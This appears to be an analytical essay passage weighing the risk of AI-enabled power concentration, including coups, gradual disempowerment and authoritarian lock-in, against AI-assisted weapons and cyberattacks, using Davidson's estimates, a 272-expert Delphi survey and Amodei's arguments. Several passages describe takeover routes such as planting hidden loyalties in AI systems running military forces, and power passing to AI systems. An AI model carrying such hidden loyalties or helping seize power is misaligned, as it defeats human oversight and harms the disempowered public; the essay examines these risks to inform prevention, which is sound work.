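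Gradual disempowerment doesn't always end in concentrated control. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems, leaving no group of humans in charge. 80,000 Hours treats the two outcomes separately for that reason, although it expects many real cases to be a mixture. An estimate of gradual disempowerment would therefore include some futures that don't belong in an estimate of concentrated control.

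Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone resists, which would be strange given how people have responded to other disruptive technologies. Jedlička expects protest, political movements and perhaps major conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI even exists, because people act on what they expect to happen. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that people would have to fight back through the same governments and media that AI companies were learning to influence, and with less economic power than before. Resistance might fail for these reasons, but a forecast should still account for it. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but a good outcome is no more likely, since a frightened government could use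 unrest as an excuse to take more power.

### What counts as extreme

Stead and Hobbs's three conditions (acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment) can distinguish extreme concentration of power from an ordinary dictatorship. The threshold is high because one actor or a small group must severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order must sustain itself. The power may be economic, political or military, or it may be control over what people know and believe.

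Suppose the president of a country of 50 million people uses an automated army to cancel elections and jail the opposition. The president has clearly acquired power through AI, and the regime could also become entrenched. Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers have usually needed the support of generals and officials, and that ordinary people have had some leverage through their labour, but this president needs neither that support nor that labour. Foreign rivals could still threaten the regime, though Davidson thinks a stronger country might make a deal to guarantee its survival.

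The case does not meet the remaining condition, because Stead and Hobbs are concerned with the disempowerment of most people in the world, and 50 million is less than 1% of the world's population. As Davidson notes, someone who cared only about the very long-term future might therefore give this coup little weight, although it would be a catastrophe for the country's people.

Even a coup in the United States would directly disempower only a small minority of the world's population. Davidson thinks a US dictator with the best AI might go on to dominate other countries, and 80,000 Hours also treats seizing one government as a possible step towards extreme concentration. Extreme concentration by that route can therefore be no more likely than the coup itself. If there were a 10% chance of a US coup and a 30% chance that it led to lasting global dominance, the chance of both would be 3%.

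### Past coups and failing democracies

Forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency suggests how likely the next one is. Past coups are the obvious reference class for a power seizure. They have been common in some countries, but 80,000 Hours notes that they almost never happen in mature democracies.

A record with no events puts only a loose limit on the risk. Suppose 30 mature democracies each went 50 years without a coup. The highest annual rate that fits those 1,500 country-years at the 95% confidence level is about 3/1,500, or 0.2%, which would give each country a risk of up to 6% over 30 years. The true risk could also be a hundred times lower, and the record would look the same. More importantly, all those years come from a world in which plotters needed soldiers, and Davidson argues that AI will remove that need.

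Forecasters have more cases of democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders gradually dismantle the limits on their own power. Backsliding has also become a more common threat to democracy than the classic coup, according to research cited in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*. Davidson's clearest example is Venezuela, which went from a fairly healthy democracy in the 1970s to an authoritarian state over several decades.

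The rate depends heavily on who measures it. The *Democracy Report 2026* from the V-Dem Institute, a research group that scores countries on how democratic they are, describes a worldwide decline in democracy that has erased the gains made since 1978. Democracy Without Borders reports that the Economist Intelligence Unit, which publishes a rival index, found a slight global improvement in 2025 after eight years of decline. Its count of full or flawed democracies rose from 77 to 80.

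Both indices show democracy in the United States getting worse. According to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* (2026), a summary of V-Dem's findings, the country fell from 20th to 51st out of 179 in 2025. That is a steep drop, but the country isn't a dictatorship, and 80,000 Hours notes that democracies rarely backslide into one.

Backsliding is probably a better guide than coups. It relies on surveillance, pressuring the media and replacing independent officials, and Davidson thinks AI could already help with some of this. Coups depend more on soldiers, whom AI would eventually replace. But no ruler in the history of either could do without human staff.

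### How Davidson reaches 10%

In the AXRP interview, Davidson estimated the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States using a chain of steps, as Righetti did for biological attacks. Davidson thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop extremely capable AI, that little would constrain their leaders, and that those leaders would want somewhat more power. Davidson thought it less likely that someone would do something as outrageous as planting a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work, and gave each of these steps about 40%. The resulting estimate was roughly 10%, which Davidson called "very made up".

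The two uncertain steps alone have a combined probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. For the total to be 10%, the steps Davidson considered fairly likely would need a combined probability of about 63%. Davidson then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company and a head of state could each attempt a coup. If the two routes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one coup would be 19%.

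Chains like this are very sensitive to small disagreements. Raising the probability of each of four steps from 60% to 80% raises the result from 13% to 41%. People who are uneasy about every step may also underestimate the result, because the steps are connected. Very fast AI progress, for example, would give companies larger leads and regulators less time, making several steps more likely together. A breakdown is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Here, much of the 10% depends on whether a hidden loyalty could spread through military systems, a technical question that researchers could investigate.

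In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Davidson gave the same 10% for a coup in the United States within 30 years, and guessed the risk would be around 2% if AI played no part. Davidson saw some risk in the next five years but gave no figure.

A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is an annual hazard of about 0.35%. But Davidson thinks the danger will probably appear and be resolved within about four years, and afterwards AI systems built to uphold the law could make coups less likely than they are now. If the whole 10% fell within those four years, the annual hazard in that period would be about 2.6%. A 30-year average would therefore badly understate the danger at its peak and overstate it at other times.

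The other published estimate concerns backsliding into authoritarianism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts about the world's ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies two of these, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight would join them by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. Without that condition, the median forecast was that the number of authoritarian countries in the group would stay at about two. Comparing these answers doesn't show how much of the risk comes from AI, because the first is the probability of a bad outcome and the second is a central estimate of the number of countries.

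The two estimates cover different events, and neither covers extreme concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it, for which no published probability seems to exist. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk of gradual disempowerment substantial without giving a number, and 80,000 Hours says only that the probability of extreme concentration is high enough to be very concerning. In one survey, 272 experts scored power centralisation alongside other AI risks, but under a broader definition.

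### Signs to watch

Even without a reliable estimate of the probability of a seizure of power, governments and researchers can monitor whether the conditions for one are emerging. Davidson suggests tracking the gap between the leading developers' models, the gap between those models and freely available ones, and how widely companies share their most capable systems. Other signs include the wealth of AI companies, the automation of government and the armed forces, and whether legislators and courts can see how officials and companies use dangerous capabilities. The most worrying combination would be rapid military automation with weak safeguards against unlawful orders.

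In *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, Snell, Mohamed and colleagues try to turn such signs into a score. Their pilot index covers 27 countries and uses 117 indicators, 29 on AI and 88 on the general health of democracy. The indicators fall into five groups: economic inequality, the information environment, conflict among elites, the state's capacity to regulate, and polarisation. Scores range from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, and a higher score means less exposure to AI-assisted backsliding.

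The index doesn't measure the use of AI inside the executive branch, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about coups and one that Snell and colleagues hope to fill. A president could automate half the civil service with AI systems personally loyal to him or her, and the country's score might hardly change. Rankings also depend on the averaging method. New Zealand ranks 10th if strengths can make up for weaknesses, but 19th under a formula that rewards balance. Since three-quarters of the indicators measure ordinary democratic health, the index may mainly show which countries are already democratic.

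### Reasons power might stay distributed

One objection is that AI won't create a permanent underclass of people who own little and can never again earn a living because AI does all the work. Economists who make this objection can point to earlier waves of automation, after which people moved into work that machines couldn't do. The remaining human tasks might even become more valuable if other work couldn't proceed without them. 80,000 Hours accepts both possibilities but replies that neither would last if AI became better and cheaper at nearly every task. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2018 that AI might replace workers on a larger scale than earlier machines ever did.

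Higher wages would weaken the argument that power could concentrate gradually, but wouldn't refute it. Owners of capital could still gain much faster than workers if they could turn money directly into AI labour. People could also live comfortably on government payments yet have very little influence. A coup requires less economic change than gradual concentration, since the plotters need to replace only the soldiers and officials who would resist them.

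Rivalry among AI developers is a stronger check, at least on companies. If a competitor's AI ran half the armed forces, one company's secret loyalties would probably not be enough for a coup. Davidson also points out that if one chief executive plants a secret loyalty, there is little reason to expect that others have done the same. Governments have long divided their armed forces to make coups harder, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* extends this idea to computer systems. Such division works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery.

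Competition offers less protection against a head of state. Rival companies may struggle to refuse a government that demands models without safeguards. Rivalry can also push companies and armies to deploy AI before testing it properly. Davidson still prefers several regulated projects to a single national one, but thinks a carefully designed national project could be safer than the present situation, in which AI companies face few constraints.

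Voters may also correct the problem. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How to halt democracy erosion* cites Brazil and Poland as countries where voters turned back an authoritarian trend. Politicians who expect to face an election have a reason to act sooner, and officials, judges and journalists can resist in the meantime. But if Davidson is right about the four-year window, the decisive events could happen between elections. In the interview that Qureshi summarises, Hadshar similarly argues that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed and may not hold against huge numbers of fast AI workers. The objection is therefore much stronger if AI progress is slow.

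Finally, software can't occupy a parliament building. Davidson agrees that AI is much better at coding and research than at controlling robots, and that current drones would probably not be enough to hold a country against its own army. A coup with today's machines would need another source of support, such as a sitting president who told the army not to intervene. The small coups in Dahomey and Ghana suggest that this requirement isn't very hard to meet in a fragile state. It is much harder to meet in a country with strong institutions, at least until machines can replace soldiers.

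### Doubts about what would help

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration second on its list of the world's most pressing problems. The ranking isn't independent support for *AI-Enabled Coups*, because Hadshar co-wrote that report and also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration. Forethought also says that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on the ranking.

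In its profile, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that little is known about solutions. Only a few dozen people work on the problem, according to the profile, and as of September 2025 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. Extra effort might therefore achieve a lot. But 80,000 Hours warns that the economic forces may be too strong to change, and that people in power could remove safeguards that became inconvenient. The ideas it finds most promising include audits for hidden loyalties, AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, protection for whistleblowers and wider sharing of safe models, but nobody has yet shown how much any of them would reduce the risk.

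Some efforts to reduce the risk of concentrated control could increase it. Publicity about how to seize power with AI might prompt ambitious people to try it, or persuade them to act before a rival does. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly.

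According to the profile, concentration could also reduce other dangers. If only one actor had the most capable AI, far fewer people could use it to make a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether concentration would help or harm overall, partly because a race to become that one actor could be dangerous in itself. Some measures avoid this trade-off. Audits, for example, can reveal tampering by a human plotter or a misaligned AI without requiring anyone to restrict access. Better security at AI companies concentrates control somewhat by slowing the spread of powerful models, but it also makes it harder for insiders to plant a hidden loyalty. 80,000 Hours expects the second effect to be larger.

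## A survey that scored both risks on one scale

The epidemic forecasts and coup estimates described so far come from different people and cover different events and periods. To try to avoid this problem, Alexander Saeri and colleagues had one panel score 24 AI risks on the same scale in late 2025. They published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panel scored weapons and cyberattacks slightly above power centralisation, but the gap was smaller than the uncertainty. Counting lost political freedom differently would put power centralisation ahead by many times that gap.

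### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 people in 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. The team invited people from its own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, recruited through professional networks, and posted a public volunteer form. The team could track responses only for the first two routes, where 826 invitations led to 163 completed surveys. Nearly half of the participants who named an employer worked at universities, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

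The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same survey several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. After the first round in September 2025, participants saw charts of the ratings and the reasons people had written down, and they could revise their answers in October and again in November. Repeating the survey this way can clear up disagreements that come only from misreading a question. The form already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

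For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely each level was over the five years to September 2030. An expert might give them 5, 10, 30, 35 and 20 points, which means a 20% chance of catastrophic harm. The study also numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and reports their probability-weighted average as a severity score. For this expert, the score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.20 × 5, or 3.55 out of 5.

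Experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues did not specify these efforts because they worried that any specific figure, such as a share of national income, would sway the answers.

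Experts scored only the risks they said they knew about, so 84 people scored weapons and cyberattacks and 80 scored power centralisation. All 272 participants were separately asked to pick the three risks that concerned them most.

### A gap of three percentage points

| Measure | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score, business as usual | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 21.0% | 18.0% |
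| 95% confidence interval for that chance | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations | 12% | 11% |
| Share of all experts who chose it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

Weapons and cyberattacks scored higher on every measure, but never by much. The two confidence intervals overlap across most of their width. Overlap doesn't prove that two averages are equal, so an interval for the difference between them is a better test. If the two groups of experts were independent, the three-point difference would have a 95% interval from about −6 to +12. The data are therefore compatible with specialists in general rating either risk higher, but make it unlikely that they see one as, say, twice as probable as the other. Some experts scored both risks, so calculating an exact interval would require their individual answers, which the team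 has published.

The top-three question has the same problem. Its percentages correspond to about 73 and 64 people, a difference of nine. Still, these were the two most common choices out of 24, which is reasonable evidence that this panel takes both dangers very seriously.

The averages also hide wide disagreement among the experts. The confidence intervals and the number of experts imply that the answers for each risk had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, larger than the average itself. If eight people in a group of ten said 5% and two said 85%, the average would be 21%, with a similar spread, but the median would be 5%. The biological forecasts discussed earlier were medians, so any comparison with these averages has to allow for the difference. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophe, and that power centralisation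 was among the risks where they disagreed more because there is no historical record to go on.

### What counts as catastrophic

The five levels cover ten kinds of harm, from deaths and financial losses to damage to privacy and democracy. A harm is catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, costs at least $100 billion, or amounts to global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with Queensland, if several kinds of harm were possible, experts had to use the highest level that applied. A cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as a catastrophe.

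An "authoritarian takeover" counts only as severe, one level lower. If the president in the earlier example used an automated army to end democracy in a country of 50 million people, that coup would probably rank below the $120 billion cyberattack on this scale, though many people would consider the coup worse.

The mixed definition is easy to overlook. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with odds of one in five that AI would either become dangerously good at weapons or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". The experts' 20% estimate also covered very large financial losses and several other outcomes. The article gives the full definition further down, but a reader who stopped at the first sentence would think the estimate was for mass death alone.

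Some participants judged harm by financial loss. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which would come to $100 billion over five years. Another, commenting on power centralisation, imagined large AI companies driving start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence out of business, and rated the harm as severe because investors might lose up to $10 billion. Such a loss is a real cost of concentrated markets, but it has little to do with a coup or lock-in.

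The first of those comments also raises the question of whether losses should accumulate. The scale doesn't specify whether $100 billion has to come from one event. In the 2026 expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expects that even if AI progress is slow, people will report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Filling in the years between gives a total of about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. AI would cause only part of that, and the total includes fraud, which the Delphi study scored as a separate risk. But an expert who added up losses over five years could reasonably score cyberattacks far higher than one who pictured a single disaster.

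The severity score adds a further distortion. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, the score is a weighted average of the numbers 1 to 5, so it treats the levels of harm as equally spaced. But substantial financial harm means losses of $1 million to $100 million, while catastrophic harm starts at $100 billion. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3.0, the same as a risk with equal chances of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Yet the expected loss from the second risk is at least $50 billion, at least 500 times that from the first.

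The probability of catastrophe is therefore the better figure for comparing large dangers. Competitive dynamics (the risk that AI developers or states race to release unsafe systems) got the same severity score as weapons and cyberattacks, 3.49, but experts gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophe, compared with 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

### If lock-in counts for more

Saeri and colleagues write that the harms within a level of their scale might not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

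If a catastrophe of either kind is as bad as one million deaths, multiplying probability by harm gives 0.21 × 1,000,000 = 210,000 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 0.18 × 1,000,000 = 180,000 for power centralisation. Weapons and cyberattacks are then the greater danger by about 1.2 to 1. If a centralisation catastrophe instead always means lock-in, and lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, the figure for power centralisation rises to 0.18 × 100,000,000 = 18 million, and it is the greater danger by about 86 to 1.

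Both calculations use the same probabilities. The order reverses once lock-in counts as worse than about 1.17 million deaths, so people who agree with every probability in the survey could still disagree about which risk is worse.

But 86 to 1 isn't a good estimate either. The levels are defined by minimums and the top one has no ceiling, so a pandemic that killed 100 million people would be in the same level as one that killed just over a million. A centralisation catastrophe also need not involve lock-in, because financial losses or widespread human rights abuses could be enough to reach the top level.

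The next table allows for both problems. Lock-in counts as 100 million deaths, as do some weapons catastrophes, and each of the other weapons catastrophes counts as one million.

| Share of weapons catastrophes that kill 100 million | Share of centralisation catastrophes that are lock-in | Expected loss, weapons | Expected loss, centralisation | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 210,000 | 180,000 | Weapons, 1.2 to 1 |
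| 0% | 100% | 210,000 | 18 million | Centralisation, 86 to 1 |
| 0% | 10% | 210,000 | 1.96 million | Centralisation, 9 to 1 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.29 million | 1.96 million | Weapons, 1.2 to 1 |

The survey has no data on either share. If no weapons catastrophe killed more than a million people, power centralisation would be the greater danger even if only about two in every thousand of its catastrophes were lock-in. A small chance of an extremely deadly pandemic could change that conclusion. Cyberattacks have the opposite effect, because a purely financial disaster isn't as bad as a million deaths, so the 210,000 in the first row may be too high.

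The experts were also forecasting only to 2030. If someone seized power in 2029, it would be hard to tell by the following year whether the new order would last, so an expert who took the term "lock-in" literally might give it a low probability while expecting the danger to grow later. Asking more experts for probabilities also wouldn't settle how many deaths would be as bad as lock-in, because that is partly a moral question.

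### Who volunteers for a survey about AI risk

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who study a danger for a living may worry about it more than others do, and that those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried still. The top-three question helps a little with the first problem, because everyone could choose from all 24 risks and not only those in their own field, but the same volunteers answered it, so it doesn't correct for self-selection. Weapons and power centralisation were the two most common answers.

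AI researchers in general may see things differently. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 of them about AI risk. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that their answers were very different from the warnings of catastrophe in the headlines. The survey concerned existential threats, a much higher threshold than $100 billion, so it doesn't directly contradict the Delphi figures, but it does show that results depend on who is asked.

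The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an extreme case, a project with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Because of how the participants were chosen, this gap of more than 150-fold exaggerates how far experts and forecasters usually diverge. But mixing the two groups in different proportions could produce almost any answer between those two figures.

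If the Delphi panel exaggerated both risks by the same factor, the ratio between them would still hold. But that ratio is only 1.2 to 1, so even a modest bias towards one risk would be enough to change the order. Saeri and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This gives some reassurance about the general level of the risks, but the agreement is too loose to help rank these two.

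### Experts against forecasters

Forecasting tournaments give far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues put the comparable estimates from such tournaments at between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But most tournament questions of this kind define a catastrophe much more strictly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Anyone would expect a lower probability for an event 800 times as deadly, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the forecasters.

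The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel included a question with a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of this by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031, apparently assuming it happens by 2050. For the experts, that implies an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031.

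This is lower than the 21% that the Delphi panel gave to weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though the death threshold here is 20,000 times lower and any kind of AI-driven event counts. Part of the difference might be that only the Delphi study counted accumulated losses and harms to democracy or privacy. Even so, the 2026 answers make it hard to believe that the chance of an AI-assisted attack killing a million people by 2030 is close to 21%.

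The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions to be resolved, on topics that included bioweapons, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters have strong records, but on these questions their accuracy was almost identical to that of experts answering in their own fields.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. A group that underestimates how fast AI improves may also underestimate the danger from it, though better AI would not necessarily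 lead to more catastrophes.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about long-term risks, so it can't show whether the worried or the relaxed participants are right. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. That rule does well when most questions concern rare events, but it could not predict the first AI-enabled coup. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a good reason for surveys like the Delphi study to publish medians as well as averages.

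### What each category mixes together

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the 21% can't be divided into biological and cyber risk. The earlier biology forecasts suggest that epidemics account for less than half of it. Assuming very capable AI, experts gave a 1.5% annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. If that chance stayed the same for five years, it would add up to about 7%. This comparison is rough because it compares a median with an average, but it suggests that cyberattacks, other weapons and financial losses explain much of the Delphi figure.

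The other category is called "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" in full, and its definition refers to growing inequality. An expert could therefore score it high because AI would make rich people richer, without expecting anyone to escape democratic control. The experts' comments show that they read the category in different ways. One stressed the gap between rich and poor countries, and another the share of the American stock market held by ten companies, most of them in AI. Unlike these two, a third expert clearly described concentrated control, imagining three AI companies that collect huge amounts of data and sell it to a government for surveillance.

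Some dangers also fit several categories. Experts scored "dangerous capabilities" separately and gave it a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, but that category also includes designing weapons and hacking. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system used to help make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. A coup carried out with autonomous weapons could belong under those two and power centralisation. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the probabilities into one overall figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

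Vasco Grilo raised another objection in a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post by Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk, not only AI. If they hardly changed, AI might not have increased the risks, and people might associate it with every danger because it is becoming part of everything.

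One participant in the study raised a similar worry about a different risk, asking whether to estimate total harm or the difference from a world without AI. The ambiguity matters for both risks compared here. Criminals hacked computers and companies built monopolies long before modern AI, so total harm could be large even if AI added little.

One way to deal with this is to ask about the risk from any cause as well as the risk from AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in later questions to its 2026 panel. Both questions were about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the risk this century at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. If AI progresses slowly, the median estimate for AI is only 2%. The Delphi study has no equivalent baseline.

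### No answer on where to spend money

The survey's averages give only slight support to the view that power centralisation is harder to reduce than the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. On average, participants estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points, or about 43%, and from power centralisation by seven points, or about 39%. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are also well placed to capture its benefits.

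Saeri and colleagues caution against reading much into such differences. Larger risks can fall further, and some measures may already be under way. More importantly, each expert imagined a different set of policies at a different cost. The researchers didn't ask which measures would work, how much they would cost or what side effects they would have. A funder choosing between DNA screening and oversight of AI developers can't tell from these results which would prevent more harm per dollar.

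The results also can't show whether guarding against one risk makes the other worse. Suppose one expert thought of restricting the best models to approved users, which might reduce attacks but concentrate control, while another thought of stronger competition law. The average of their answers would show both risks falling and hide the conflict. At least one participant assumed that the mitigations would "target safety, not competition" and therefore expected little improvement in power centralisation. Asking experts to score both risks under the same named policy would have been more informative.

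### Earlier surveys and a different approach

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an earlier tie between the two risks, from a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace and others. The survey asked 1,345 AI researchers to judge eleven scenarios for the next thirty years. The same share, 73%, saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in two of them: dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. More researchers were this concerned about false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%), and slightly fewer about worsening inequality (71%).

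These percentages show how many respondents were worried, not how large each danger is. Respondents might think an engineered virus unlikely but terrible, and more authoritarian control likely but less destructive. The results can't separate likelihood from severity, as the survey's organisers point out. The survey is also three years old, and AI has changed enormously since. Most of the press coverage focused on a different result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critical article, describes headlines that all concentrated on a 5% chance of human extinction.

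*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) measured perceived likelihood and harm separately for a terrorist attack with biological or chemical weapons and for extreme income inequality. People first gave the probability that each would happen in the next decade or two, then rated how serious it would be on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. Separate questions help show whether two people disagree about how likely a risk is or how harmful it would be. However, both sliders started at the bottom, which may have pulled answers down, and income inequality is at best a partial stand-in for concentrated control.

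The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel asked about events that researchers can later check, whereas the Delphi study placed every harm on one scale. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031, 52% more than with slow progress. The same experts gave a 5% chance that at least three more of the ten largest economies will join China and Russia as authoritarian states by 2040. The Delphi panel's judgement about power centralisation will be much harder to check, because people could still disagree about whether a catastrophe had occurred.

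## Rankings by argument: Amodei, Barak and others

The Delphi study turned each expert's view into percentages. Others have ranked the two dangers by argument, using few or no numbers. Their rankings are less precise but in one way easier to test, because a reader can look for the premise the order depends on and ask whether it is true.

### Amodei's order

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appearing in one country in about 2027. They represent millions of copies of a very powerful AI system. A national security adviser would have to ask what these people want, whether terrorists could hire them to destroy things, and whether a dictator or a company could use them to take power. The adviser would also worry about economic disruption and the side effects of rapid change.

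Amodei thinks people should worry about the use of AI for destruction and, "likely substantially more so", about its use to seize power. He doesn't rank all five risks, but he puts biology first among the means of destruction. He ranks cyberattacks lower because they are much less likely to kill people, and because defenders have some hope of keeping up with AI-assisted attackers if they invest enough.

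He never argues in one place for ranking concentrated power above destructive misuse, but the case can be pieced together. Like Davidson, he expects AI to free rulers from their dependence on people who might refuse orders. A ruler with autonomous drones, software that reads everyone's messages and propaganda tailored to each citizen would be extremely hard to overthrow. Other countries could resist only with AI of comparable strength, and the leading country might keep pulling ahead, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Some governments already have the means and the inclination to try this.

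A lot depends on that last premise. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China, which would make it far more likely than an engineered epidemic on any of the estimates above. But this differs from the global dictatorship he also fears. China has about 17% of the world's people, so even permanent repression there would not meet Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration. Much of that repression already exists, so only the increase and the lower chance of it ever ending should count as a risk from AI. Amodei's argument that this could lead to a global dictatorship also assumes that one country gains a lead nobody can close.

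He partly answers this by arguing that several powers could keep one another in check while each government represses its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Those people would have no powerful AI of their own. The argument can therefore hold even if no power gains a runaway lead, provided that the loss of freedom in several countries is as bad as a major pandemic.

### Deaths and permanence

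Most leaders of AI companies seem to fear biology more. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that almost all the AI leaders its reporters asked privately named the same greatest worry, a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. A month earlier, Amodei and senior figures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta had signed an open letter calling for more safeguards against AI-derived bioweapons. Axios doesn't say how many leaders it asked, and calls the scenario plausible but not likely. People may also fear a pandemic most because it is easy to picture, so the answers don't amount to an estimate of expected loss.

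The main reason to rank concentrated control higher is that it might never end, whereas the survivors of a pandemic that killed millions would probably still have their governments and laws. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, also considers the loss of self-government a disaster in itself. In his July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that rule by AI or by a few unelected people would be a bad future even if everyone were well off.

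But Amodei also describes an irreversible worst case for biology. "Mirror life" would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Existing enzymes might be unable to break these organisms down, so they could spread without limit and, at worst, destroy all other life. Scientists warned in 2024 that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades, and Amodei thinks an AI system far stronger than today's might make this possible sooner. Extinction is at least as irreversible as a dictatorship, so irreversibility alone can't justify ranking concentrated power above biological misuse. Amodei gives no figure for either risk, but if a lasting global dictatorship were half as bad as extinction, a 2% chance of it would be as serious as a 1% chance of extinction from mirror life.

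*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, ranks the risks in a similar order from almost opposite assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to make anyone all-powerful, and think concentrated power is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They still consider concentrated power and other systemic harms, such as inequality and mass surveillance, far more important than catastrophic accidents or attacks. For systemic harms to occur, AI only has to amplify how people and organisations already use technology to advance their own interests. The agreement means that concentrated control could deserve the higher rank whether AI develops quickly or slowly. But the agreement is only partial, because Amodei mainly fears totalitarian rule, while Narayanan and Kapoor's list of harms includes lost jobs and a weaker free press.

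### Many weak attackers, a few strong actors

In a footnote, Amodei distinguishes between weak and strong actors in much the same way as Shlegeris. He worries most about the number of possible attackers when the risk is destruction, and about those who are already strongest or closest to AI when the risk is a seizure of power.

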